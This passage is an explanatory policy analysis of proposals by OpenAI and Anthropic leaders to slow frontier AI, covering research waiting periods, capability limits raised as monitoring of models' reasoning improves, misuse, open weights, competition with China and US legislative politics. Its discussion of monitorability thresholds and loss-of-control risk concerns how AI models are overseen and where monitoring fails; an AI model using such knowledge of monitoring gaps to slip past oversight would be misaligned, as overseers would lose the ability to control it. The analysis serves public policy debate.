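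The more a new model would speed up research, the more a wait slows development. If the new model would make research s times as fast, working with the old model during a wait of W days sets the developer back by W × (1 − 1/s) days.

| Speed-up from the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 3 days | 14 days | 21 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
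| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

A wait has little effect while AI is a modest help and a much larger effect when AI does most of the work. It also limits how often each new model can help build the next, to about four times a year with a 90-day wait, compared with 26 with a 14-day wait. This makes a wait a sensible defence against an intelligence explosion, but it does not limit the size of each jump, and after four large jumps AI could be far beyond people.

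The exemption for safety work could weaken the rule, because research that makes a model easier to control often makes it more useful too, and Anthropic decides which work counts as safety. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that no outsider can check the training delay either, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date. The blog points out that the company had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in October, as a risk to its business. Evaluators inside the company could answer some of these doubts if they had full access and could publish their findings.

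### What moving limits do to the trade-off

A moving limit lets the benefits of AI keep growing, because people keep the models they have and get better ones whenever developers meet the next standard. The benefits of AI far beyond human ability would come later, and under OpenAI's plan some might never come.

The plans cover criminal use of the models in less detail. Altman and Brockman ask for standards that minimise misuse, but their test for the first threshold is whether people can monitor the model. A model could reason openly enough to pass and still help someone make a weapon. Better monitoring would help a company notice such a customer, but the company cannot see what people do with open weights or a stolen copy.

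In the first worked example, stopping at the middle level was worth 16 units. Suppose there is a level halfway between the middle and the top, with a benefit of 60 and misuse harm of 9.5. Raising the limit to that level is worthwhile once its loss-of-control harm falls below 34.5. If misuse harm were 30, loss-of-control harm would have to fall below 14. A regulator who looked only at monitorability would raise the limit at the same time in both cases.

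Amodei's plan covers misuse better. According to UA.News, the testing would focus on biology and hacking as well as loss of control. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. The waiting period itself does not prevent misuse, since a company could in principle sell a model to the public while waiting to use it for research.

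As with other plans that rely on safeguards, open-weight models would need a lower limit, and that limit could not rise when better monitoring justified raising the limit for other models. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* asks whether developers of open-weight models would accept a shared cap.

### Who pays for going first

Both companies say caution hurts their competitive position. Altman and Brockman write that OpenAI's training halt in September came "at a real competitive cost", and that OpenAI did not know whether other laboratories were working to comparable standards. OpenAI also gave up a launch when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra that month. Amodei called six weeks a "very substantial" delay in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google, meanwhile, released four Gemini 4 models between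 mid-October and 18 November.

This is a good argument for common rules, though each company also has commercial reasons to want its rivals to slow down. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, criticized Amodei's essay. He thinks rules for the biggest developers would let those with large legal teams write them and shut newcomers out, and that Amodei doesn't consider who would keep the regulator in check.

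If only the United States slowed AI development, it might lose less of its lead over China than the usual objection assumes. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American companies. This fits Daniel Kokotajlo's view that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power or automated research would use up part, but probably not all, of the American lead. These estimates favour a national law, though an unknown amount of China's progress may come from stealing secrets, which slower releases would not prevent.

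Others think the companies are asking for too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's limit would permit some of what the bill would ban.

The two governments that matter most, the US and China, have shown no interest in a slowdown. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis expressed support after Amodei's first essay, but Donald Trump rejected the idea and Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook". Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in the new Congress, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and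 67 in the Senate, so even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need about 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

Wiblin thinks narrower measures could pass with support from both parties. One would forbid companies to train more powerful models until they had secured the weights of their existing ones against theft. This would be a conditional pause aimed at misuse, and inspectors could check computer security without first agreeing on how to measure intelligence.
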